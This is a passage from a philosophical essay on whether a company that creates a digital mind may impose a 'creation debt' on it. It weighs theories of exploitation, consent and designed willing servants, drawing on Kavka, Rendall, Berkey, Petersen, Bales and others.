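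Faraci gives a simple example of such a theory. It is good but optional to make people better off, and anyone who does so must distribute the gains fairly if possible. These principles are consistent, and together they imply that a company may decline to hire Qaifa but may not hire her on unfair terms when it could afford fair ones.

Even people who judge acts entirely by their outcomes can reject the claim. Zwolinski wrote that it seems obviously true on their view, but Faraci replies that this holds only if they value nothing except welfare and autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. They could also count fairness as part of what makes an outcome good. Faraci sketches a theory that puts welfare first when an agent has to choose between welfare and fairness, but puts fairness first when the agent has an option that secures both. An employer who can afford fair wages has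 such an option, so on this theory hiring on unfair terms is wrong. Faraci admits that this weighting is ad hoc and offers it only to show that such a theory is possible.

The two versions of the company case differ under this theory. In the cheap version, the company and the mind both do well on the milder terms, so the company cannot defend harsher terms by appealing to a conflict of values. In the costly version, the mind can keep at most 15 without causing the company a loss. If fairness required more than that, the company would have to choose between creating the mind at a loss, creating it on unfair terms and not creating it at all.

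Kates thinks Faraci is slightly unfair to defenders of sweatshops. They don't deny that fairness matters. They think a wage is fair if the worker accepts it and it is better than her alternatives, so the disagreement is about what fairness requires. This correction is helpful, but it makes the defence less ambitious. The nonworseness claim was supposed to show that the terms of a deal couldn't be wrong, so nobody would have to examine them. If the claim depends on a theory of fairness, we do have to examine them.

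Zwolinski and Powell sometimes argue that the firm doesn't keep an unfair share. When critics complain that a worker earns a dollar for making a shoe that sells for $100, they answer that most of the money goes on advertising, retailers, materials and transport, and that the firm's rate of profit is no higher than in other competitive industries. Faraci considers this a better kind of defence, because it accepts that keeping an unfair share would be wrong. In the costly version, the company can make a similar argument, since almost everything it takes goes towards the cost of creation. In the cheap version, nearly half of what it takes is profit, and it would have to justify keeping that much.

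## What makes a deal that benefits both sides exploitative

Whether the company may keep its profit of 90 in the cheap version depends on what makes a deal exploitative when both sides gain. Berkey, in *The Exploitation of Work*, first sets aside employers who force people to work, lie to them about the job or withhold their pay. These employers usually exploit their workers too, but force, lies and theft would be wrong even without exploitation. The hard cases are those in which a worker knows what the job involves, takes it freely and ends up better off.

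Taking advantage of someone's vulnerability isn't always wrong. Dentists, for example, earn their living by treating people in pain. A theory of wrongful exploitation has to explain how a sweatshop owner differs from a dentist, if there is a difference. Philosophers have given several answers, which conflict even more about the company case than about sweatshops.

### An unfair price

Alan Wertheimer thought whether a deal is exploitative depends on its price. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* explains the idea with Joe, a motorist stranded in a snowstorm who would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. Jane would do it for 50, but she is greedy and plans to ask for 100. Then Ann arrives, who would also accept 50. Unless the two women collude, the price falls to 50.

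Wertheimer argued that 50 is also the fair price when Ann isn't there. If Jane is alone and charges 50, she still gains from Joe's bad luck and he still has no choice, but she isn't taking unfair advantage of him. The test for exploitation is therefore whether someone did worse than they would have in a competitive market.

Many sweatshops pass this test. If a factory could pay more and still make a profit, a rival could hire its workers away by offering slightly higher wages. Where rivals compete like this, wages are already as high as competition can push them, and forcing them higher would cost some workers their jobs. Richard thinks defenders of sweatshops rely on this reasoning more than they realise, and that it makes the nonworseness claim largely unnecessary. Jason Brennan, one of these defenders, imagines "Unproductive Bob", whose work is worth only $1 an hour to anyone. Bob can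 expect to earn about that much, and Brennan concludes that nobody is taking advantage of him, because an employer gains almost nothing by hiring him.

The company does worse on this test than the sweatshops. Creators competing to create the same mind would undercut one another until their prices just covered their costs. If we ignore any return for tying up money for ten years, the price would be 100 in the cheap version and 185 in the costly one. The harsh terms charge 190, so they overcharge the mind by 90 in the cheap version and 5 in the costly one. Competition can't reduce the debt later, because rivals can't offer to create a mind that already exists.

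Richard's main objection is that competition doesn't extend as far as Wertheimer's test requires. Workers compete for jobs, but once hired they leave the market and take instructions from managers. Economists explain that firms work this way because bargaining over every task would cost too much. Richard argues that more competition could always produce a fairer wage than the going rate, but the extra bargaining would cost everyone too much. If so, the efficient wage isn't the fairest one available, and a firm can't prove its wages are fair by pointing out that the market set them.

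Rendall reports a simpler objection from the philosopher Ruth Sample, that a market standard lets us criticise deals that depart from the norm but not the norm itself. In many societies, the usual terms of marriage leave women with most of the housework even when they also have full-time jobs. A man who offers his bride these terms meets the market standard, but that doesn't make the terms fair.

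This weakness could be serious for digital minds. Suppose creators in the cheap version make so many minds that each one's lifetime earnings fall from 200 to 110. A company that charges only the 100 it spent leaves its mind with 10, just as the harsh terms did. By Wertheimer's test, this is not exploitation. That may be the right verdict on the company, which makes no profit, but it would be surprising if the whole practice became fair because creators had driven earnings down by making more minds.

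Marxists set a much stricter standard. On G. A. Cohen's account, as Berkey describes it, workers are exploited whenever people who did none of the work of producing something take any part of its value. The engineers who built the mind might be entitled to a share of its earnings, but investors who only put up the money would not be entitled even to get it back. On this view, the milder terms are exploitative too. But investors who expected to lose everything would not pay for minds, so anyone who holds this view must find another way to fund them or accept that there will be none.

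### Would existence have a market price?

Joe's limit of 100 makes sense because he can compare being towed with staying where he is. A mind that doesn't exist yet has no such starting position. We could suppose, looking back from its later life, that it would have accepted any price that left that life worth living, but this gives only a maximum price, the same one the non-identity defence allows. To find a fair price below that maximum, we have to look at what creators would accept.

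Rendall compares the couple in Kavka's slave child case to a seller with a monopoly. If one possible child rejects their terms, they can offer existence to another, but each child can be born only to them. Rendall asks us to imagine fairer bargaining, in which possible children could also choose among all the prospective parents who made them an offer. A child would then easily find a couple who didn't insist on slavery.

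But there is no limit to the number of possible children, and some might offer their freedom to be created ahead of the others. Rendall replies that most parents would refuse this bargain even if a child could propose it, because part of what they gain from having children is seeing them do well.

This reply is plausible for human parents, but it doesn't apply to a company that creates minds for profit, because such a company may care about a mind's welfare only as far as it affects the mind's work. If all creators were like this, only competition among them would keep the price down, and competition can't push it below the cost of creation. Rendall also suggests that unfairness between parents and children tends to even out, because most people have the chance to be both. But a mind that keeps 10 over its whole life couldn't afford the 100 it costs to create another.

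The imaginary market still helps show why a company can't excuse a harsh debt by saying that the mind got the best offer anyone made it. It was the only offer because no other creator was bidding, as when Jane is the only rescuer on the road. To apply Wertheimer's test, we work out what the price would have been if there had been other bidders, which doesn't require supposing that anybody was waiting to be born.

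### Basic needs and respect

An employer can pay the market wage and still leave someone without enough to live on. Jeremy Snyder objects to the nonworseness claim because he thinks companies have a duty of beneficence, or a duty to help, towards the people they employ. On this approach, an employer exploits its workers if it could afford to meet their basic needs but doesn't, as when a sweatshop could pay a living wage but pays less. As Berkey notes, Snyder and most other critics excuse an employer that would go out of business if it offered better terms.

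How we should judge the company depends on what the mind needs. Suppose it needs 3 a year beyond its running costs to live decently, or 30 over its life. The harsh terms leave it with only 10. In the cheap version, the company could let it keep 30 and still make a profit of 70, so it has no excuse for the harsh terms. In the costly version, letting it keep 30 would mean a loss of 15, so the company may be excused, although it could still have given the mind its profit of 5.

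If the mind needs only half a unit a year, this approach, like Magnusson's right to decent conditions, gives it no grounds to complain about the company's profit of 90. The same problem arises with well-paid human workers, but their employers have to accept that people need food, sleep and somewhere to live. A company that designs minds could deliberately make them need very little and then take almost everything they earned. A frugal person doesn't deserve lower wages for being frugal, and it is hard to see why a mind should be entitled to less because its maker designed it to be frugal.

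Sample's own view is one of several that explain exploitation as a kind of disrespect. On one such view, we exploit people when we take advantage of their vulnerability and treat them merely as a means to our own ends. A sweatshop owner does this if he gets as much out of his workers as he can without a thought for their interests. The company also does this, in both versions of the case, if its directors see the mind only as a source of income.

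Berkey points out that this test misses some exploitative employers. An owner might pay slightly more than he has to because he cares about his workers. He isn't treating them merely as a means, but if they are still very poor and he could easily pay much more, most critics would say that he exploits them. Similarly, a kind director might persuade the company to let the mind keep 11 instead of 10. The mind would be almost as badly off, but no one could still accuse the company of ignoring the mind's interests.

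A respect-based theory of exploitation also has to explain why giving poor people bad jobs is more disrespectful than doing nothing for them. This is difficult, because ignoring people in desperate need can be disrespectful too. The problem doesn't arise for creation, because a company that creates no mind has nobody to disrespect. Respect is therefore a better basis for the indebted mind's complaint than for the sweatshop worker's.

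### Power over the debtor

Some critics care less about what the weaker party receives than about the power the stronger party has over them. Nicholas Vrousalis, for example, connects exploitation with domination. Berkey uses Vrousalis's example of a woman trapped in a pit. A passer-by could easily get her out but threatens to walk away unless she promises him a large sum. Like the passenger with the life preserver, he has a duty to rescue her, but he also acts objectionably by using her helplessness to make himself richer.

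If that is the central wrong, a sweatshop owner exploits his workers when he uses their poverty to make them accept whatever terms suit him. Raising their wages would help, but they might still be at his mercy. Likewise, if the company has this kind of power over the mind and uses that power to collect 19 a year, it exploits the mind in both versions, regardless of what the mind cost to create.

A theory of domination can distinguish between arrangements that look alike in money terms. Suppose one mind pays 19 a year under a fixed contract, can choose its own employer and can go to court if the company breaks the contract. Another pays only 12, but the company can switch it off, change its memories or raise the payments whenever it likes. The second mind keeps 80 while the first keeps 10, but on this view the second may still have the more serious complaint, because everything it has depends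 on the company's goodwill.

But having no alternative can't be enough to make a deal exploitative. Joe has no alternative when Jane charges him 50, and Wertheimer also observed that most of us can't avoid buying food from supermarkets. A supermarket can't charge as much as a starving person would pay, because its customers would go to a competitor. Richard reports this as a reason to look at prices rather than at whether someone could refuse. A defender of the domination view can answer that competition stops a supermarket from having power over its customers. But Jane does have power over Joe and chooses not to abuse it. If she still exploits him, then every lone rescuer who asks for petrol money exploits the person they rescue.

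### When the creator makes the need

Jane finds Joe already stranded, and the sweatshop owner usually finds his workers already poor, but the company creates a mind that needs things only the company can supply. The mind was never better off, unlike a motorist whom someone strands in order to sell him a tow, but the company still can't claim that it merely found the mind in need.

Some of these needs are unavoidable. Any digital mind needs a computer, just as any baby needs food. We usually think a baby's complete dependence on the parents who made it gives them a duty to look after it, and it would be very odd for them to treat that dependence as bargaining power. Similarly, a company that creates a mind may be entitled to recover the cost of its hardware, but the fact that the mind would die without the hardware is a reason to keep the mind running rather than to charge it more.

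The company could also give the mind needs that serve only the company's interests. It could store the mind in a format that no other company's machines can run, train it for work that only one customer buys, or make it dread being away from its maker. The company then couldn't defend its terms by pointing out that nobody offers the mind a better deal, just as a printer company that blocks other manufacturers' ink can't defend its ink prices by pointing out that nobody offers a cheaper cartridge.

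The non-identity defence does not justify keeping the storage format secret, because the company could publish it the day after the mind starts running, and the same mind could then move elsewhere. If the company keeps the format secret to protect its payments, it is using the mind's dependence, which it created and could remove.

Artificially locking a mind to the company that made it matters for all the tests, because the lock keeps the price high by excluding competitors, increases the company's power, and may leave the mind unable to get help if its needs go unmet. A mind could reasonably complain about such a lock even if its debt were modest. A company that built its minds to run anywhere and let them work for anyone would have a better claim to be an ordinary creditor, though it would still have to justify the size of the debt.

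### Profiting from injustice

Berkey bases his own account on a duty he thinks rich companies have to the global poor, not just on the individual deal. He argues in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* that multinational companies exploit workers if they profit from the unjust policies that keep those workers poor, hire them on sweatshop terms and do nothing else to help them.

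Berkey imagines a clothing company choosing between towns in the United States, China and Bangladesh. On a scale of wellbeing, their residents are now at 50, 15 and 13. If the company hires the Bangladeshis on local terms, they will rise to 16. Berkey finds it implausible that this would wrong them but not the Chinese workers the company passed over, who would stay at 15. He thinks the company owes something to the whole group of poor workers and can meet this duty by giving some of them decent jobs.

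The duty needn't be very demanding. In another of Berkey's examples, an owner who could make $200,000 a year by paying as little as possible might have to accept $100,000 and spend the rest on his workers. The account is harder to defend when competition leaves a firm with no money to spare. If every firm were in this position, hardly any would count as exploitative, even though their workers were victims of injustice. Berkey answers that many multinationals are very profitable and could pay more without endangering their business.

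The account seems to imply that the first digital mind ever made is not exploited in either version. No unjust policy made the mind poor, because it had no life before the company created it, and there is no group of needy possible minds that the company ought to be helping. Because the account traces exploitation to earlier injustice, it can't easily explain how the company, the only party the mind has ever dealt with, could exploit the mind from its first moment. This is a serious gap if we think the company could exploit the mind by taking 190 from it.

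Berkey's account becomes more useful once many minds exist. The law might forbid them to own property, change employers or go bankrupt, and companies that profited from these rules would resemble Berkey's multinationals. He also notes that a large number of desperate applicants weakens each one's bargaining position, so a firm profits from the vulnerability even of people it doesn't hire. Unlike a factory owner, a company that can copy minds can create these applicants itself. If a mind asks for better terms, the company can start a thousand more that will do the same work and will also need jobs.

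### Kavka's extorted price

Kavka applied the idea of exploitation to creation in 1982, in his discussion of the slave child. As Rendall explains, Kavka condemned the couple for two reasons. The boy's life falls below the minimum quality that everyone's life ought to reach, and the couple use their "unearned position of control" over who gets to live to extort unfair terms from him. Kavka compared them to someone who discovers water during a drought and sells it at extortionate prices, which are unfair even though thirsty people will agree to pay them.

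In the company case, if the mind can live decently on 1 a year, Kavka's appeal to a minimum doesn't help it, but it can still complain about the price. This complaint depends partly on whether the company's power to create the mind is "unearned". The couple did nothing special to gain the power to have children, but the company paid for its power, so it is more like someone who drilled a well than someone who stumbled on a spring. We would expect the driller to charge more, especially if the well cost nearly as much as the water could ever bring in. Even so, the cost of drilling doesn't entitle him to whatever thirsty people will pay, and in the cheap version the company charges almost twice what it spent.

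Kavka also objected to the way the couple use their child. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and Kavka revised this rule to cover bringing people into existence as well as how we treat them afterwards. The couple have the boy only for the $50,000, so they break the revised rule even though he is glad to be alive.

Parfit replied in the same year that a rule against using people doesn't solve the wider problem. If we deplete natural resources or bury nuclear waste, we may make life harder for people in the distant future, but we aren't using them, since we would do the same if we expected nobody to live after us. The rule therefore can't explain why these policies are wrong.

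This is a good objection to Kavka's rule as a general solution, but it doesn't excuse the company. A creation debt makes money only if the mind exists, works and pays, whereas people who bury nuclear waste have no interest in those who suffer its side effects. If anything, the company makes more use of the mind than the slave child's parents make of him, because the parents take their money once and hand him over, while the company profits from the mind's work for ten years.

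The company may say that it doesn't use the mind *merely* as a means, since many good parents have had children partly to help on the farm. This is a fair defense only if it matches the company's conduct. If the directors would cancel the project as soon as it stopped being profitable, and give the mind's interests no weight in setting the terms, they created it merely as a means. The accusation is much weaker if they limited the payments for the mind's sake.

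### Rendall on fair shares

Rendall develops Kavka's complaint about price into a theory of what we owe to the people we create. He thinks we should first avoid creating people whose lives are not worth living, then try to ensure that people have enough for a decent life, and then give them their fair share of benefits and burdens. The last requirement is needed because someone can have enough and still get less than their fair share. In an example from Kavka, a woman takes a pill before sex that heightens her pleasure but will leave her child without a thumb. Stopping to take it also changes which child she conceives. A life without a thumb can be a very good one, so the requirement of a decent life doesn't explain what is wrong. Rendall says she takes more than her share of the benefits of having a child.

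Another of Rendall's examples comes closer to creation debt. A poor couple have a daughter and can give her all the basic necessities, but she will have to work from the age of 14 to help support the family. He finds nothing wrong with their decision to have her. But if they gave her exactly the same living conditions and spent her earnings on luxuries for themselves, we would condemn them for exploiting her.

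The daughter lives equally well in both stories, just as the mind keeps 10 in both versions of the company case. The stories differ in what the parents do with her money. In the costly version, the company resembles the poor couple, since nearly everything it takes goes towards the cost of creation. In the cheap version, it takes 90 for itself. Rendall's theory therefore explains why the harsh terms could wrong the mind in the cheap version but hardly at all in the costly one, as long as the mind has enough to live decently in both.

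Rendall accepts that creators may ask for something in return. He contrasts them with people who only influence which person exists. If someone delays your mother in the supermarket, and she therefore conceives you that evening instead of somebody else, you don't owe anything to the person who delayed her. He compares someone who charges for this to a trustee who gives an inheritance to whichever heir offers him a cut. The heir is better off for the deal, but the trustee has contributed nothing to the inheritance. Parents and the company do contribute, because they bear the costs of creating someone whose life produces benefits that can be shared.

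A debt imposed on people who don't yet exist can be fair. Rendall gives the example of governments that borrow to pay for public works and leave future taxpayers to repay part of the loan. If the money goes into something productive, both generations can gain. This counts against the view that nobody should be born owing anything, but it doesn't justify every debt. Taxpayers who inherit a bridge and a reasonable bill have less to complain about than taxpayers whose grandparents claimed nearly all of its future toll revenue for themselves.

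The theory doesn't say exactly how large a fair share is. Rendall admits that this depends on a wider theory of justice, and that people with different theories will draw the line differently. This is a limitation, but many cases don't require an exact line. We can know that nine tenths of the surplus is too much for the company to take without knowing whether it may take a third or a half.

A more serious difficulty is who can complain. Rendall uses Joel Feinberg's example of ticket touts who buy up seats for a baseball game and resell them at high prices. Their buyers are delighted to get in, and without the touts other fans would have had the tickets. Rendall thinks the touts have still exploited the buyers, because buyers as a group get less than they should, even though these particular buyers do better. He says the same about future people. The injustice is impersonal, meaning it doesn't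 depend on any particular person being worse off.

Rendall needs an impersonal wrong because he is discussing choices that change who exists. If creation debt were wrong only in that way, the mind itself might have no complaint. But the company could have run this very mind on the milder terms. The mind is like a fan whom a tout has already chosen to get the ticket. He could sell it to her at the normal price, so she can complain on her own behalf when he charges nine times as much.

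### Selling an AI's labour

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, apply the idea of exploitation to digital minds. They imagine a company called OpenMind that scans thousands of human brains and uses the data to build Emma, a computer emulation with at least the mental abilities of an ordinary adult. OpenMind tests and reshapes her until she reliably does what it wants, then sells her work to customers.

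A human in Emma's position would normally have to agree freely to the work and be paid for it. Emma didn't freely consent and has no guarantee of fair pay. OpenMind could design her to enjoy working for nothing, and she might sincerely say that she loves filing taxes. Bradley and Saad don't think her enjoyment would help much, because the company controls her completely and shaped her attitudes through suffering, deception and brainwashing. They conclude that OpenMind plausibly exploits her when it makes her work.

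They argue, much as Hurley and Weinberg do, that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, even if Emma's life is good overall and OpenMind would not have created her otherwise. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, you can't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that you once helped her get a large pay rise. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenMind, since the colleague could have had the rise without the theft, whereas OpenMind says it had to test Emma to create her safely. But this excuse covers only the testing, because OpenMind doesn't need to keep Emma's wages to make her safe.

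For companies that run many copies, a better answer is that benefiting one person doesn't make up for wronging another. Bradley and Saad point out that generously compensating later versions of Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind mistreated or destroyed. Likewise, a company with a thousand indebted minds can't answer one mind's complaint by cancelling another's debt.

Paying Emma would be an improvement, but Bradley and Saad doubt that it would be enough. Even if OpenMind opened a bank account for her and deposited the market rate for her work, she would still have had no proper chance to look for other jobs or give informed consent, and she might not be able to access the money. Bradley and Saad compare her to slaves and prisoners, who can be exploited even when their masters or jailers pay them.

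Creation debt can make harsh terms look generous on a payslip. A company could credit a digital mind with its full earnings of 20 every year, then deduct 19 for the debt. An inspector who checked only the wages would find nothing wrong. To judge whether the mind is paid fairly, we have to look at what it keeps and why it owes the rest.

Emma's case is less useful for deciding whether the debt alone would be exploitative, because OpenMind also deceives her, confines her and rewrites her beliefs. Berkey sets such wrongs aside because they can be explained without a theory of exploitation. A company could avoid them by telling its mind the truth from the start, leaving its values alone and letting it work for anyone, while still collecting 19 a year. Bradley and Saad's argument about pay would then be weaker, since the mind would have chosen its job and received the market wage, though it still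 would not have agreed to the debt.

Bradley and Saad extend their argument to capable successors of today's language models, without claiming to know that these systems will have interests of their own. In Emma's case, they think that even a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her. A company would likewise have to justify keeping the proceeds of work done by systems whose moral standing is this uncertain, even before anyone could be sure that the systems had interests.

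## Consent from a mind that could not be asked

When Qaifa takes the factory job, her acceptance is some evidence that the job is good for her, and anyone who wants to stop the deal has to override her decision. According to Zwolinski and Powell, her acceptance can also release the company from a duty to pay her a fair wage. A mind with a creation debt has accepted nothing, because it owes 190 from its first second, before it has an opinion about anything. The company therefore has to justify collecting the money by the benefit alone.

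A benefit that nobody asked for is usually a poor reason to charge someone. If a window cleaner washes your windows while you are on holiday, you are better off, but you don't owe him his usual fee, let alone whatever clean windows are worth to you. The company can reply that the window cleaner could have waited and asked, whereas it had nobody to ask. That excuses the company for not asking, but the mind still hasn't agreed to the debt. Doctors and guardians also deal with people who can't consent, and we hold them to stricter standards for that reason.

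The company therefore needs a substitute for consent. It could argue that the mind would have agreed, or that the mind agrees now that it exists. It could also build a mind that is certain to agree.

### What the mind would have agreed to

The company argues that if it could have offered the mind its terms beforehand, the mind would have waived any right that the debt violates, since it would presumably have preferred a worthwhile life to none. Kavka considered the same argument about the slave child. As Rendall explains, the boy might have given up his freedom in exchange for being born if his parents could have bargained with him. Kavka replied that agreement in such coercive circumstances "does not imply that the agreement is a fair one".

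Kavka's reply doesn't depend on the word "coercive", which someone could dispute because the company threatens only to create nobody, as it has every right to do. The mind would have said yes whether the company wanted 120, 190 or 199, so its hypothetical consent doesn't show which of these is fair.

We rely on hypothetical consent in medicine. A hospital that treats an unconscious man can bill him, partly because he would have agreed to the treatment if awake. He would probably also have agreed to give the hospital his house, but nobody thinks it may take the house. We use his hypothetical consent to decide whether to treat him, and we set the price in some other way. At most, the same reasoning shows that a digital mind would have wanted to exist and been willing to pay something for it.

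Rendall borrows an example from Arthur Kuflik about a housing shortage with 1,000 applicants for 10 flats. If the law lets tenants waive their right to a habitable home, some will sign it away to get a flat. As with the ticket touts, the successful applicants may be delighted, but tenants as a group do worse. Rendall thinks we should refuse to recognise such waivers, whether from tenants or from future people. The analogy is incomplete, because the unsuccessful applicants, unlike minds that nobody creates, are real people with nowhere to live. Even so, a tenant's delight at getting a flat is very weak evidence that the flat is fit to live in.

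Jeffrey Reiman, whose argument Rendall also discusses, imagines consent coming instead from a meeting of everyone who is alive now or will live in the future. They care about having good health and enough money, but not about being a particular individual. Reiman thinks they would reject any rule that made people waive their rights in exchange for being a particular individual. Rendall adds that they could dismiss the threat behind such a rule. If a mother says she will conceive later unless her child gives up a finger, the child can answer that he will simply be born as someone else.

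This works fairly well in the cheap version, where the company would still have a reason to create some mind on milder terms. In the costly version, the company threatens to create nobody, which is harder to dismiss. Reiman's meeting also has a problem with who attends. If the people there forbid harsh terms, the costly minds will never exist, so they won't be at the meeting to object. Someone who thinks existence is a benefit will say that Reiman has left out the people who had the most to lose.

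A company that wanted to copy an existing mind could ask that mind first. Suppose the mind agrees to be copied on condition that the copy owes 120. The copy will remember agreeing, and the original could have refused and carried on with its life. This is much closer to consent than anything the company could get for its first mind. But the original won't have to pay. If the copy is a different person, the original has signed a contract on someone else's behalf, as the slave child's parents did. Its agreement would count for more if it expected to wake up as one of the two and didn't know which, because it would then have a reason to bargain hard.

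### Being glad to exist

Once the mind is running, the company can ask it what it thinks. In a passage that Rendall quotes, the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests that if someone is later glad to have been conceived, we might regard this as a retroactive waiver of his rights. On this view, a digital mind that is glad to exist could be treated as having consented after its creation.

But the company could ask the mind two different questions. To answer "Are you glad we created you?", the mind has to compare its life with never having lived. To answer "Do you accept paying us 19 a year?", it has to compare keeping 10 with keeping 80, or with whatever else the company could have offered. The mind can therefore be glad it was created and still think the payments are unfair.

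The mind could be glad to exist on the harsh terms or the milder ones, and in the cheap version or the costly one. If gladness counted as a waiver, it would excuse any terms that left the mind glad to be alive. Hypothetical consent has the same problem, except that here the mind actually answers.

Treating a feeling as a waiver is also odd. If a friend owes you $50, you can waive the debt by telling him to forget about it, but not by having a good weekend. To waive its claim against the company, the mind would have to know that it had one and decide to give it up. If it did this after three years, it might be excusing the company for the 57 it had already paid, but it would not have agreed to the other seven payments.

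The mind might also forgive the company, as people sometimes forgive their parents for things they had every right to resent. But forgiveness wouldn't support the non-identity defence, on which the company never wronged the mind.

Explicit acceptance of the terms would be much better evidence than gladness, but its value would depend on the circumstances. A mind that runs on the company's computers has a reason to be agreeable, and one that has always been in debt may not know what else is possible. Moving the mind to other hardware and telling it about other arrangements would help with these problems, but not if the company had designed it to accept.

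### Petersen's willing servants

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends building robots that want to serve us, even if they are intelligent enough to be persons. He thinks slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and a robot that has loved doing laundry from its first moment isn't working against its will. Breeders have similarly produced retrievers that love to fetch, and it would be unkind to stop the dogs from fetching. But Petersen considers it plainly wrong to rewrite the desires of a person who already exists.

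In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that creates people to order. One button creates somebody with ordinary human desires. Others create a person who loves mathematics and isn't tempted by tobacco, one who likes nothing better than making other people happy, or one who loves clean laundry. He argues that there is no principled place to draw a line between these cases. Over millions of years, evolution might produce humans who loved mathematics and disliked tobacco, and we wouldn't think them any less free than we are. Petersen finds it hard to believe that an exact duplicate of such a human, made by the machine, would be less free merely because someone had designed it. And if a person can freely pursue a designed love of sculpture, he sees no reason why another can't freely pursue a designed love of laundry.

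The Kantian objection is that we would use these people merely as a means. Petersen answers that they would be pursuing their own ends while serving ours. He also considers the objection that a life of laundry is unfulfilling, and replies partly with the non-identity problem, since a person created to be a sculptor instead would have been a different person from the laundry lover. He accepts that creating the sculptor may be better if we can create only one of them. But he thinks it is permissible to create the laundry lover as well, just as it is to create other lives that are worthwhile but imperfect.

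A company could try to extend this defence to debt by building a mind that loves repaying its maker. Each payment of 19 would delight it, and it would have no other use for the money. If designing someone who loves laundry is acceptable, it isn't obvious why designing someone who loves repaying a debt would be wrong.

However, the limits Petersen sets make it difficult to defend the debt in this way. He thinks a person must be able to reflect on their desires and reject them, even if this is as hard as it was for Gandhi to reason his way out of eating. If a laundry robot rejected its desire to do laundry, Petersen says, forcing it to continue would be slavery, and it would be free to leave. He then asks what would happen to the family that had paid for the robot. He tentatively suggests that people could commission robots without owning them, much as they pay an obstetrician to help deliver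 a baby. Parents don't get a refund from the obstetrician if the child grows up to disappoint them.

While the mind wants to pay, the company doesn't need a debt, because it can accept the money as a gift. The debt makes a difference only if the mind stops wanting to pay, and then its earlier willingness doesn't justify enforcing the debt. The company could reply that ordinary borrowers must also keep paying after they regret their loans, but those borrowers agreed to borrow. It could also reply that it is demanding money and not a particular kind of work, but a mind that earns 20 and owes 19 has little choice about how much it works.

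Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something fishy about designing servants. In the earlier article, he warned that we would have strong incentives to find arguments for robot servitude convincing, and that we should leave a wide margin for error. That advice also seems sensible for a company that stands to make 90 from each mind.

### The charge of manipulativeness

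In a 2019 article, Bartek Chomanski grants Petersen that artificial servants might bring more benefit than harm and might be autonomous on some accounts of autonomy. His objection concerns their designers. Following the philosopher Marcia Baron, who drew on Aristotle, he describes manipulativeness as a vice of being too ready to steer other people's choices. In his view, programmers have this vice if they give a mind desires so strong that it would find it psychologically almost impossible to choose any life except serving them. He thinks they would probably have it even if the mind had a one-in-five chance of choosing something else, though he concedes that any threshold might be arbitrary.

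Directors who build a mind to welcome its debt fit this description well. They arrange for it to agree and treat its ability to judge the terms for itself as an obstacle. But Chomanski's charge is mainly about the directors' character. Like Bramble's account of Wilma, it doesn't clearly give the mind a complaint, and it doesn't explain why the mind should get any money back. It would also apply to directors who designed a mind to welcome the milder terms. The charge is a stronger objection to the company's evidence, because a company that designed a mind to agree can't use that agreement to show that the terms are acceptable.

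Maciej Musiał takes the criticism of designers further. In 2017 he argued, as Bales (2024) reports in *Against Willing Servitude*, that deliberately choosing someone's desires before they exist impairs their autonomy, whatever the desires are. In later work he applied Chomanski's charge of manipulativeness to the designers of minds made for paid work. These minds could change jobs, quit altogether and develop interests nobody had planned. Musiał thinks their designers would still be manipulative, only less so. To avoid being manipulative at all, designers would have to give a mind no built-in desires or choose them at random, and let it revise them later. He doesn't say they must do this, because he thinks manipulativeness is sometimes justified. It might be right, for example, to ensure that a mind doesn't want to make others suffer.

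On this view, nearly every company that created minds for profit would be manipulative, so it doesn't explain what is especially bad about a harsh debt. But a mind's acceptance could be better evidence if, as with Musiał's random minds, nobody had planned its attitude to the debt. The mind might then easily have objected, so we would learn something from its not objecting.

A company could get round this without designing any desires. It could create a thousand minds at random, ask each whether it accepted the harsh terms, and copy only those that said yes. The copies' agreement would be as predictable as if a programmer had written it into them.

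### Bales on autonomy

Bales argues that creating servants with no desires unrelated to their service impairs their autonomy. If he is right, the contented mind would have a complaint of its own. He makes his example as favourable to creating such servants as he can. They are roughly as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving us, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. Nobody has brainwashed them, since they have wanted to serve from the beginning.

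Bales assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to have their desires. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and makes her psychologically just like Ann. Ann seems autonomous, but Beth doesn't. This counts against the idea behind Petersen's duplicate, that people with the same psychology must be equally free. It doesn't refute Petersen, though, because the dean overwrote desires that Beth already had, whereas the laundry lover never had any others. Bales therefore needs to explain how someone's desires can be an imposition even if they have had them from the start.

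His explanation is that we disrespect someone's agency if we create them so that everything they want depends on what we want. A servant of this kind vacuums because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a character invented by Thomas Hill, a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her deference seems to show a lack of self-respect, and Bales thinks the servant's deference would go deeper, because the wife at least has some desires of her own. Biology also gives us desires that we didn't choose, but it isn't an agent, so it can't be disrespectful. Bales doubts Musiał's broader claim for a similar reason. A creator who chose someone's goals for the sake of that person's flourishing, and left them plenty of freedom to pursue it, might not impair their autonomy.

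A mind that lived only to enrich its creator would closely resemble Bales's servant. Its delight in paying would be part of its grounds for complaint, because the company gave it that delight in order to be paid, but the delight would also make it less likely to complain. Bales's argument is weaker if the mind has friends, hobbies and ambitions, and is merely more willing to pay than it otherwise would be. Bales says that labradors aren't willing servants in his sense, because they want many things that no human has asked them to want.

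The company could answer Bales with the non-identity defence. Bales rejects its premise that we wrong people only by leaving them worse off. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier. Bales also appeals to the slave child, and suggests that anyone who creates a person without the autonomy they need to flourish wrongs that person. He believes this gives us strong, though not necessarily decisive, reasons against creating willing servants. Like Petersen, he ends by admitting that he may be mistaken. He assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history and relationships and doesn't try to prove it, so readers who reject both claims have no reason to accept his conclusion.

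### Asking afterwards

Suppose the company starts the mind with no debt, explains the harsh terms and asks whether the mind will accept them, without having designed its answer. The mind could then agree to make future payments, much as an adult agrees to take out a loan. But it couldn't consent to being created, because it would already exist.

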